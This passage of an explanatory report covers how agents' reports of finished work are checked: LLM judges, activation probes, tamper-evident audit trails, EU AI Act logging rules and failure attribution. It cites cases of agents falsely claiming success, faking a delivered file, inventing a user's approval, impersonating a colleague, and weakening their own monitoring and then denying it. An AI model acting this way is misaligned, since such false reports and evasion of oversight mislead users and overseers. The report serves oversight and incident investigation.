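The studies gave their models different jobs, and the difference in results is less surprising once the details are side by side.

| | Claims in coding reports | Customer-service tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the model | Does the record support this claim? | Did the agent complete the task? |
| Evidence supplied | The report and the transcript before it | The conversation and tool results, or part of them |
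| Source of the right answer | People who read the transcript | The final database and the wording of the closing message |
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini |
| Best result | Macro-F1 of 93.06% | AUROC of 0.64 |

An F1 score cannot be converted into an AUROC score. F1 is calculated from yes-or-no decisions and AUROC from a ranking, and only F1 depends on how common unfaithful claims are. But the gap is too large for the choice of measure to explain all of it.

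Yang and colleagues left out claims that could not be settled from the transcript, so their detector always had enough evidence. Advani's judges had to infer from a conversation whether a database they could not see matched the correct one. The coding study also used a much newer model, which probably helped.

Using a newer model does not by itself make checking reliable, though. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether finished code was correct. Half of the code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra, which did well at comparing claims with a transcript, did badly at judging code. Judging code is probably harder because the reviewer has to work out how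 the code behaves in every required situation, while checking a claim only requires finding the relevant record.

Checks are also more accurate when they use better evidence about the system. In *MultiVerse* (2026), LLM judges compared an agent's changes to a database with those of a reference solution, and human reviewers agreed with 97.5% of their decisions. The reviewers agreed with 92% when the judges assessed the agent's final message instead. The judges' explanations, which the reviewers saw, may have influenced them. Most users also have no reference solution. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a judge that read the record of a run with ordinary programs that read the state of the application. The programs matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks. The judge matched them on only 95, because some runs looked nearly right on the screen.

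A judge can also inspect the system itself. *AJ-Bench* (2026) gives the judge tools and instructs it to confirm that the claimed changes exist. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three video clips when the user had asked for one. Two other judges approved the work, but a verifier that looked in the app's media store found the extra clips.

However, inspecting the system does not reveal whether the report is honest. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent tried and failed to deliver audio clips by a route it had no permission to use. One agent admitted this, while the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later completed the delivery properly, so an automatic check of the final state gave them the same full reward.

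A checker that measures only the outcome can give a dishonest agent a higher score than an honest one. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the label's filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion. Checking a report of finished work therefore requires both the final state, to judge the work, and the transcript, to judge the report.

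### Signals inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier (a probe) to look for patterns in them. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether an agent's final report would claim success that its run did not support.

They recorded 3,210 runs of three small models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The runs included possible tasks as well as the impossible ones that Guo and colleagues had designed, with broken tools or missing files. People labelled 940 of the final reports as unfaithful. The probe combined activations from the first step, the last few steps and the final report.

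The probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93 on the three models, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best LLM judge. Its advantage in F1 was smaller, at 0.79 to 0.80 against 0.70 to 0.77. The probe can also run while the agent is still working. When its score rose above 0.5, the agent received an automatic instruction to review its evidence and disclose any failure or substitution. With a prompt that pressed the agent not to give up, this reduced unfaithful reports from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma. An honesty prompt alone was less effective, leaving the rates at 33.1% and 37.7%, but combining it with the probe lowered them to 9.8% and 14.0%.

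Part of this improvement may come from the review rather than the probe. Xu and colleagues did not test an agent that received the same instruction to review its evidence at fixed points. All the unfaithful reports came from impossible tasks, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise tasks that cannot succeed, which would make it less useful for detecting when an agent skips files it could have read. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so most customers of commercial services could not use such a monitor, but the developers of those services could build one.

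### What a flag is worth

A checker with high accuracy can still be wrong about most of the reports it flags. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports are false, and a checker catches 80% of the false reports and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 80 false reports and 90 true ones, so only 47% of its flags are right. It also misses 20 false reports.

In general, if a share b of reports is false, and the checker catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share w of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

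bc / (bc + (1 − b)w).

The result depends heavily on how common false reports are, even if the checker stays the same.

| False reports per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | True reports flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 47% |
| 370 | 296 | 74 | 63 | 82% |

The last row uses roughly the rate that Yang and colleagues found. If a team's agents rarely make false reports, most of the alarms it sees will be false, and its reviewers may stop taking alarms seriously.

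The checker in the example is still useful because a person can examine 170 reports instead of 1,000, and only 2.4% of the 830 unflagged reports are false. Whether that is low enough depends on what the reports are about. Twenty wrong descriptions of a button's colour may not matter, but one false report of a working backup could. If a deployment, deletion or payment depends on a report, someone should inspect the system even if the checker doesn't flag the report. The team can estimate how many false reports the checker misses by examining a random sample of unflagged ones.

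False alarms do less harm if the agent handles them first. In their main experiment, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 20 programming requests in a row, each building on the code from the last. Working alone, the agents ended with fully correct code in 51% of these sequences. This rose to 59% when the agents got one message after each failed request saying that verification had failed, and one chance to repair the work. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, the agents left it working about 98% of the time. Rejecting one correct result in ten lowered the share of completed sequences by at most 2 percentage points.

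Telling the agent once which test had failed helped about as much as three rounds of telling it only that something was wrong. But giving the agent a chance to repair its work also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of sequences in which it broke something that had worked. After a repair, the checker should therefore recheck the earlier claims as well as the corrected one.

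## Keeping a record of what the agent did

People can check an agent's report against the transcript only if somebody kept the transcript and the agent could not change it. Even an unaltered transcript usually contains the command but not what the credential allowed or who approved the action. An audit trail is a fuller record, protected from later changes, of who or what took each action, on whose authority and with what result. People need it to trace a failure to its source and decide who is responsible for the damage.

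### What an entry should contain

The record should answer the questions that people ask after an incident. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each action: what the model proposed, which automatic rules evaluated it, who approved it, what ran, what changed, what information the agent used, which software versions were running, and which agent delegated the task. The list has no separate field for the original request or for the credential, which was central to the PocketOS deletion.

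The entry below adds both. In this invented case, a developer has asked the agent to delete staging databases that nobody has used for 90 days.

| Field | Sample entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 187, at 14:03:22 UTC on 12 November 2026 | When did it happen? |
| Request | Ticket 2291 from T. Novak: "Delete staging databases unused for 90 days" | Who asked, and for what? |
| Delegation | From the main agent, in entry 163, for staging databases only | Which agent passed the task on, and with what limits? |
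| Agent | Subagent `cleanup-2`, with the exact versions of its model and harness | What acted? |
| Credential | Token number stg-07, staging only, expires at 15:00 | What could the agent have done? |
| Information read | The provider's list of databases from 14:01:10, stored in entry 181 | What did the agent rely on? |
| Proposed action | Delete the database `orders-old` | What did the model ask for? |
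| Automatic check | Deletion rule, version 12: ask a person | Which rule applied? |
| Approval | T. Novak at 14:02:51, with a copy of the prompt | Who agreed, and to what? |
| Command sent | The exact request and the provider's number for it | What ran? |
| Reply | "Accepted" | What came back? |
| Change | Before: 3.2 GB, last used on 6 June. At 14:04:05: no longer listed, recoverable until 14 November | What changed? |

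Even the fields that look redundant can hold different values. The harness may add an account or a region to the model's proposal before sending the command. "Accepted" means only that the provider will try to delete the database, so the last field has to come from a read-after-write check.

The most useful field for finding a false premise is the one that records the information the agent read. An investigator can open entry 181 and check whether the list was accurate and recent. The field proves that the list was in the agent's context, but not that it influenced the model's choice.

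The copy of the prompt matters because a prompt may not name the real target, as with Grigorev's `terraform destroy`. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend a digital signature that ties the approver to the specific action. Without one, an approval may be just a name in a text field, and Fable 5.1 has made up a user's approval before.

Separate fields also make a long record easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and looked for the automatic check on one destructive action. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the right field returned just the relevant entry. The researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, and compared their format with plain text logs, so the gain over an existing commercial audit system would probably be smaller.

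### Who should write it

An agent should neither write its own audit trail nor be able to edit it, since its account of its work may be false. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work and that one had then denied it.

The harness and the affected service should each keep a record, because each has information that the other lacks. The harness has the user's request, the context and the tool call. But if the tool call starts a script, like the one that deleted 48,218 files, the harness may have no entry for the individual deletions. A cloud service can log every request and the credential sent with it, but not what the user asked the agent to do. An investigator can match the two records using the service's request number. If the service logged a deletion and the harness has no matching entry, either something acted outside the harness or the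 harness failed to record it.

Both records need to be kept where the agent can't alter them. Many harnesses run on the user's machine, where an agent that can run commands may be able to empty the log file. The harness can instead send each entry straight to a separate account, using a credential that can add entries but not change or delete them. Some storage services also offer write-once storage, which prevents changes for a set period. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

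An operator's own log may not be enough for outsiders. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator. If a customer and a software company disagree about whether the customer approved a deletion, the customer has little reason to accept a log that only the company could have written or changed.

### How a hash chain reveals alteration

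A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and changing the text almost always changes the value. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, calculates each hash from the previous hash and the entry's number and contents. It uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces a 256-bit value.

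A toy hash function shows how the chain works. It computes each entry's hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the number of the deleted server and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 100.

| Entry | Action | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted server 412 | 100 | 700 + 412 = 1,112 | 112 |
| 2 | Deleted server 530 | 112 | 784 + 530 = 1,314 | 314 |
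| 3 | Deleted server 275 | 314 | 2,198 + 275 = 2,473 | 473 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Deleted server 531". Its hash should now be 315, but the stored hash is still 314. If they change the stored hash to 315, entry 3 still lists 314 as the previous hash. They can hide the change only by recalculating entry 3 as well, which changes its hash to 480.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can make it consistent again, because a computer can quickly recalculate a very long chain. Keeping a copy of the latest hash elsewhere protects against this. An auditor who received 473 last week would know that a chain with 480 in the same place is not the original. The toy function is also weak because entry 2 would have the same hash with "server 1530" as with "server 530". With SHA-256, finding such a match is practically impossible.

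The last entry is the chain's weakest point because no later entry depends on it. If someone deletes it, the remaining entries still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and the chain alone revealed the change at every position but the last. In their tests, adding a combined hash for each group of 100 entries revealed changes there too. Neither method could detect an internally consistent second version of the log, which they detected only by comparing it with hashes they had already published.

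They published the hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. They estimate that publishing one hash for every 100 actions would cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions. A company could instead send signed hashes to its auditor or use a timestamping service. Both options are simpler, but the parties have to agree in advance on whom to trust. With any of these methods, the newest entries remain unprotected until the next hash goes out, which could take up to 100 seconds at one action per second and one hash per 100 actions.

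A hash chain protects log entries whether or not they are true. An intruder who takes over the harness can add false entries with valid hashes, and the chain cannot reveal an action that was never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built it. Checking the log against the service's separate record is more practical.

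### Linking a change to the original request

A Git commit normally carries a name and email address from the settings on the machine, so an agent's commit can look like its user's. To link the commit to a session, the harness can add a labelled line, called a trailer, to the end of the commit message, for example with `git commit --trailer "Agent-Session: s-481"`. The audit trail should also record the commit's identifier. A developer who finds a faulty line can then use `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, read the session number in its message and open the session's entries.

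Anyone can type a trailer into a commit message, so the commit identifier in the protected record is better evidence. However, commit identifiers change when developers rewrite the project's history. Many teams combine an agent's commits into one before merging, and the audit trail then refers to commits that no longer appear in the main history. Teams can keep the audit trail linked to the merged code by also recording the pull request and the final merged commit.

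When subagents are involved, every entry needs one identifier for the whole job and another for the entry that led to it. In the sample, the deletion in entry 187 can be traced to entry 163, where the main agent delegated the cleanup, and from there to Novak's ticket. The harness should pass these identifiers along, because a model could drop or miscopy them. The limits in the delegation field help reviewers tell whether a subagent exceeded its instructions or the main agent gave it too much freedom.

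Such links also save searching. When Bindschaedler and colleagues checked whether another agent had delegated a destructive action, a text search for "delegation" returned 13 entries, while the link led directly to the right one. If the agents belong to different companies, the researchers recommend a signed statement of what the delegating company allowed, because that company could otherwise later deny having authorised the work.

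### Standards for tracing and identity

Companies that build agents, harnesses and monitoring tools need a common format for their records to be compatible. The most developed format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how programs report their activity. OpenTelemetry calls one operation a span and a set of linked spans a trace. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool.

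The conventions are still marked "Development", and names can change between versions. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that one update replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name would miss newer records. According to a tutorial, learn-traeai's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, programs record message text only if someone turns this on. A team that relies on the default may therefore know that an agent called a tool but not what the agent had read beforehand.

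Work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project at NIST, the US standards agency. According to Biometric Update, the project would examine how to trace an action to the agent that did it and then to the person who gave the agent its permissions. It would adapt existing login standards, such as OAuth and OpenID Connect. NIST accepted comments until 2 April, including on how to prevent someone from later denying an agent's action (NIST, 2026). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a talk scheduled for 10 November on the next steps.

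| Proposal | Purpose | Status in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | Common names for the steps of a run | In development, with no official release by late August | No protection against alteration |
| NIST's identity project | Tracing actions to an agent and a responsible person | Concept paper, with comments closed in April | No technical specification yet |
| Agent audit format at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards | Hash-chained log entries, with optional signatures | Draft | No published test, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues |
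| Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder | Detailed entries that outsiders can verify | Research prototype | Cannot ensure that every action reaches it |

None of these is a finished standard for an audit trail. A team can use OpenTelemetry's names in its traces now, provided it records which version it used. The team itself will have to add the approvals, credentials and protection against alteration.

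### Volume, secrets and retention

A record of an agent's actions costs little to store. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues used 512 bytes per action, compared with 272 for a plain log, and added about 0.05 milliseconds. A record of 100,000 actions would take up 51 megabytes. Tool outputs need far more space, but even at 20 kilobytes each they would total 2 gigabytes, which would cost 3 cents a month at Railway's storage price.

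A log's contents are a bigger problem than its volume. When an agent opens a settings file, the output may include a password, which a complete log will then contain. The log should record a credential's number instead of the credential, and the harness should remove recognisable secrets before writing an entry. These filters find keys with a known format but can miss a password in an ordinary sentence. The team should therefore encrypt the outputs, restrict who can read them, and replace any credential that still ends up in the log.

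Logs also contain personal data, such as customer records that an agent retrieved and requests and approvals from the company's staff. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can read only those three. A phone number replaced with its hash can still be recovered, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for a match.

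Deleting personal data can conflict with keeping a hash chain, because removing an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive contents and storing them separately from the data used to calculate the chain. When the retention period ends, it erases the contents but keeps the entry and its hash, then adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain remains valid, and an auditor can still verify that the system made a particular decision. Another method is to destroy the encryption key, but this fails if someone can recreate the key from a master key. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that whether such methods satisfy European data protection law depends on the circumstances, including whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person.

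Short retention periods limit these risks, but some mistakes take a long time to surface. The bill for the oversized Azure database arrived after six months, when a log kept for only 30 days would no longer have covered the mistake. Investigators can also use old logs to study questions that nobody had thought of when the agents ran. After agents misbehaved in a test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. DHInsights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) puts the number of earlier runs at roughly 40,000. The institute could not search them if it had deleted the transcripts after each test.

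One compromise is to keep the short entries for several years and the full outputs for perhaps a year. This keeps a long-term record of who did what while limiting how long the most sensitive text is stored.

### Why a model's reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave this reasoning out of their record, although it may seem the obvious place to look for the cause of a mistake. The reasoning varies between models and versions, it may reveal private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

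Customers may also receive only a summary of the agent's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's investigators had to work from one, and DHInsights reports that they could not tell how faithfully it reflected the agent's thinking. Even the full reasoning text can omit important information, as it did in Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview.

The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping where the contract allows, separately from the audit trail. If an agent wrote that a volume belonged only to the staging environment, an investigator knows to check that claim first. But the evidence for what happened has to come from the commands, the replies and the state of the system.

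### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I), and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III). The logging duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it professionally.

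| Article | Responsible party | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires logs that help identify risks and major modifications and let the provider and the deployer monitor the system. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't require a hash chain. Both Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, which reproduces Article 19, and the European Commission's *Article 26* state that other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different retention period.

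These duties do not apply yet. An amendment signed on 8 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

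An ordinary coding agent probably falls outside these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system mainly by its provider's intended purpose, and Annex III does not list writing software. The closest category is the operation of critical digital infrastructure. In that category, the Commission treats a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk because it directly protects people and property, but not systems that manage support tickets or optimise a network. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the organisation using the system must also have official status as a "critical entity". An agent that maintains a car-rental company's servers would therefore not qualify, even though its mistakes could shut down the business.

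The exemption depends on how companies sell and use the agent. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the whole system may count as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A customer can take on the provider's duties by giving a general agent a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants. Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026) notes that the employment category includes monitoring and evaluating workers, so a company that used an agent to rank its developers from their audit logs could fall under the Act. Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

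## Finding the step that went wrong

A complete log shows what an agent did, but it may fit several explanations of why the work failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to blame the earliest failure that the record can support, not the last visible error. They also need to work in an order that neither destroys evidence nor adds to the damage:

1. Stop further changes. Pause the agent and its subagents and revoke their credentials. The agent should not attempt a repair yet, because it may still be acting on the false premise.
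2. Preserve the logs and the system state. Copy the transcript, take a snapshot of the affected disks and databases, and note the versions of the model and the harness. Do this before questioning the agent, since new messages may cause the harness to replace old ones with a summary.
3. Build a timeline from the records of the services that the agent used. Match them to the harness's entries by request number, because the clocks may disagree.
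4. Compare each of the agent's beliefs with what was true at that moment, which may differ from what is true now.
5. Find the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the harm.

### A correct command after a false premise

In this invented case, a user asks an agent to copy last year's invoices to an archive and then delete the originals. Each of the 8,000 invoices is 2 megabytes.

| Step | Agent's action | Agent's belief | What was true |
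|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the folder | It holds 800 invoices | It holds 8,000 |
| 2 | Starts the copy and gets the reply "Job 77 accepted" | The copy has started | The copy has started |
| 3 | Asks for the status of job 71 and reads "Complete" | The copy has finished | Job 71 was last week's copy, and job 77 has copied 1,000 invoices |
| 4 | Writes "invoices archived" in its task list | The copy has finished | Job 77 has copied 1,500 |
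| 5 | Finds that the archive has grown by 4 GB, though the originals take up 16 GB | The archive compresses files | Job 77 has copied 2,000 |
| 6 | Deletes the originals | They are no longer needed | Job 77 has copied 2,500, so 5,500 are lost |
| 7 | Reports that the invoices are in the archive | The task is complete | Most of the invoices are gone |

The command at step 6 has the right target and does what the user asked. It would have been the correct next step if the copy had finished. The first error is the miscount at step 1, but the agent never uses that number, so correcting it would change nothing. The decisive error is at step 3, where the agent doesn't ask about job 77. If it had, it would probably have waited.

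Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express this definition as a formula. Let Z equal 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τᵢ be the run that would have followed if the agent had done step i correctly. The decisive step is then

i* = min{i : Z(τᵢ) = 0}.

Correcting step 5 or step 6 would also have saved the invoices, but step 3 came earlier. Other definitions can pick out a different step. *AgentRx* (2026), a collection of 170 failed runs, labels the first "unrecoverable" critical failure in each. Read literally, that definition picks out the deletion at step 6, because the agent could still have noticed its mistake before then. An incident report should therefore state which definition it uses.

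The end of a real run can be just as misleading. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the last 80 turns would see the agent waiting but not the mistake that came before.

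The researchers had a language model, Claude, read 95 failed runs from teams of agents and record where each error began. Half of the errors began within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error, such as the archive's size at step 5, before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs.

In 88 of the runs, people had also labelled the decisive step, and the model placed the origin of the failure earlier than the labelled step in 37 of them. The two tasks differed slightly, because the model had to find the earliest fault that led to the failure, whether or not correcting it would have been enough to prevent the failure. The model may also have been wrong in some of these cases.

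The harness can also be at fault. A text search of 58 runs from one agent system found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the human labelers blamed a different agent.

### How well models find the step

Those labels come from Who&When, a 2025 dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, people named the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the best automatic method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

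Newer methods trace how information passed between steps before identifying the one that went wrong. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links each step to the earlier ones whose content it used, then checks whether later steps repeated or corrected a suspected error. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of popular films, another agent overlooked one film when comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five films instead of six. The method correctly identified the comparison as the error, rather than the retrieval or the final answer.

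*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result and gives the model only the steps that seem to have contributed to it. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps in a run by their wording.

| Method | Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When | 69% | 45% |
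| CoLFA | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| DeFA | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| CoLFA | LongRCA, with an average of 156 steps per run | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| RecordRoute | TraceElephant, natural failures | Not tested | 27.1% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, planted errors | 85.1% | 88.5% |

The Who&When figures can't be strictly ranked because Luo and colleagues gave their model the correct answer to each task, Liao and colleagues did not, and the methods used different language models. The figures for Liao and colleagues also combine their separate results for the dataset's two parts. Still, accuracy in identifying the exact step has more than tripled since 2025. It remains low on long runs, where investigators most need help. On LongRCA, even the best method came within five steps of the correct step only 36% of the time.

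RecordRoute's unusual result of 88.5% comes from tests on errors that researchers had planted. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro was built by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each, and keeping the runs that then failed. The labels are reliable because the inserted error is known to have changed the outcome, but inserting an error can also leave traces that reveal where it is.

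Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such a trace in the runs of one agent system, ALFAgent. The agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error, so a rule that always chose the last step with reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these labels scored almost as well or better, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in reasoning for the later steps.

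RecordRoute may also depend partly on such traces. It still found 86.75% of the planted errors after the researchers hid the words that carried the content, which suggests it was not checking whether statements were true. Its 27.1% on natural failures is a better guide to how useful it would be after a real incident.

These methods can still provide a shortlist. On another set of natural failures, RecordRoute's first three choices included the decisive step 77.8% of the time. Random choices included it 34.6% of the time, because the runs averaged only about nine steps. An investigator can start with the shortlisted steps but should also check the others against the service records.

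A model that can run code may be more useful for deciding whether the agent or the task was at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a model judge that investigated failures by running tests in a sandbox. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with people was 0.833, compared with 0.929 between people. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task.

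### Replaying the run with one step corrected

Most of these methods, like the experts who labelled Who&When, only reason about what would have happened if a step had been different. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators should test this by running the changed version. They restore the system to a point before the suspected error, change one thing, and let the same agent continue.

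In the invoice case, the team would restore a copy of the system as it was just after the request at step 3, replace the status of job 71 with that of job 77, and let the agent continue. It would need several replays with the correction and several without it, because a model can produce different outputs from the same context. Even without the correction, the agent might rarely repeat the original deletion.

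Suppose the agent deletes the originals too early in 14 of 20 unchanged replays and in 1 of 20 corrected ones. The 95% Wilson intervals are 48% to 85% and 1% to 24%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the rates had been similar, step 3 would probably not be the decisive error.

A restored system can also differ from the original in ways that are hard to detect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a model and simulated tools that sometimes failed at random. They saved the system at 24 points, restored it, and compared what followed with the original run. The restored system behaved differently from the original at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the difference.

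The differences arose because the saved state left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined the tool failures. Saving that position removed every difference. The final grade was the same in all the runs, so checking only the outcome would have missed the differences, though they might not have mattered here. An investigator should first confirm that an unchanged replay matches the original run. If the model runs on a provider's servers, an exact match may be impossible, in which case the team can only compare how often each result occurs.

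The outside world also changes. By the time the team replays the invoice case, job 77 has stopped because its source files are gone, so the team has to build a stand-in archive where the job is still running. The replay must never use the real archive or real credentials, since it tests whether the agent deletes something.

As after any rollback, the agent's history has to match the state of the system. Damage left in the system can affect later results considerably. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite the ChainSWE experiment, in which agents repaired a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from correct code, and 36.5% when it started from the code left by their earlier repairs.

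### What an agent's confession is worth

Users often ask the agent what happened before they look at the logs. The PocketOS agent wrote its reply after the event, in answer to a question that assumed it was at fault. Crane presented the reply as a confession "on the record", but it was not a stored account of how the model had chosen the command.

Different parts of the confession need different checks. The transcript can confirm or contradict the agent's statements that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had not read Railway's documentation. No log can confirm that it guessed about staging, although earlier messages might show the assumption. The statement "I violated every principle I was given" is too broad to help anyone find the cause.

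A leading question can prompt an agent to admit to a mistake that the log shows it didn't make. Suppose the user in the invoice case asks, "Why did you delete the invoices without checking the copy?" The agent might apologise for not checking. It had checked, but it had asked about the wrong job. If the team believed the apology, it would add an instruction to check every copy before deleting the originals, and the same mistake could happen again.

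In an experiment described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, researchers placed the same wrong claim either in a model's own earlier reasoning or in a message from another source, such as the user or a tool. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim was 23 to 93 percentage points higher when it seemed to come from another source. The claims came from mathematics and logic problems, so the effect may differ in an incident review. It is still worth giving the transcript to a new session as another agent's work, instead of relying on the original agent to find its own error.

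Longer reasoning does not necessarily make an agent's account more reliable. In Advani's study of customer-service agents, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length, falsely reported success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate in the study. Its reasoning tended to justify the claim that the task was complete instead of checking it.

An agent's explanation can still provide leads. In the missing-tables case, the agent's second answer was useful because it came from rereading the code, so anyone could confirm it by reading the same lines. An investigator can get more such answers by asking neutral, specific questions, such as "Which job's status did you read, and where is the output?" The investigator should add an answer to the timeline only after someone has found the matching record.

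### From incident report to repeatable test

An incident report should let a reader who was not there check its conclusion. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) offers a useful model from its review of 263 failures. The reviewers gave each failure one main label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supported, and separate labels for later problems with checking and repair. They linked every decision to the record of the run. A report on the invoice case could look like this:

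| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | 5,500 invoices lost, with the number recovered so far |
| Timeline | The seven steps, each linked to a log entry |
| False premise | The agent believed the copy had finished when it was one-eighth done |
| Decisive error | Step 3, supported by 20 corrected and 20 unchanged replays |
| Missed evidence | The archive's size at step 5 |
| Missing controls | The status reply did not name the files, and deletion took effect at once |
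| Agent's explanation | "I did not check", contradicted by the log |
| Still unknown | Why the agent asked about job 71 |

Adding the missing controls is often a better repair than trying to prevent the decisive error. The team cannot guarantee that a model will never confuse two job numbers, but it can change the archive so that it lists the files in each job and delays deletions. Restarting the agent from an earlier saved state may not help, since Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restarted agent would have followed again.

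A diagnosis can also improve later work. When Deng and colleagues added their diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into written guidance for agents, accuracy on new tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

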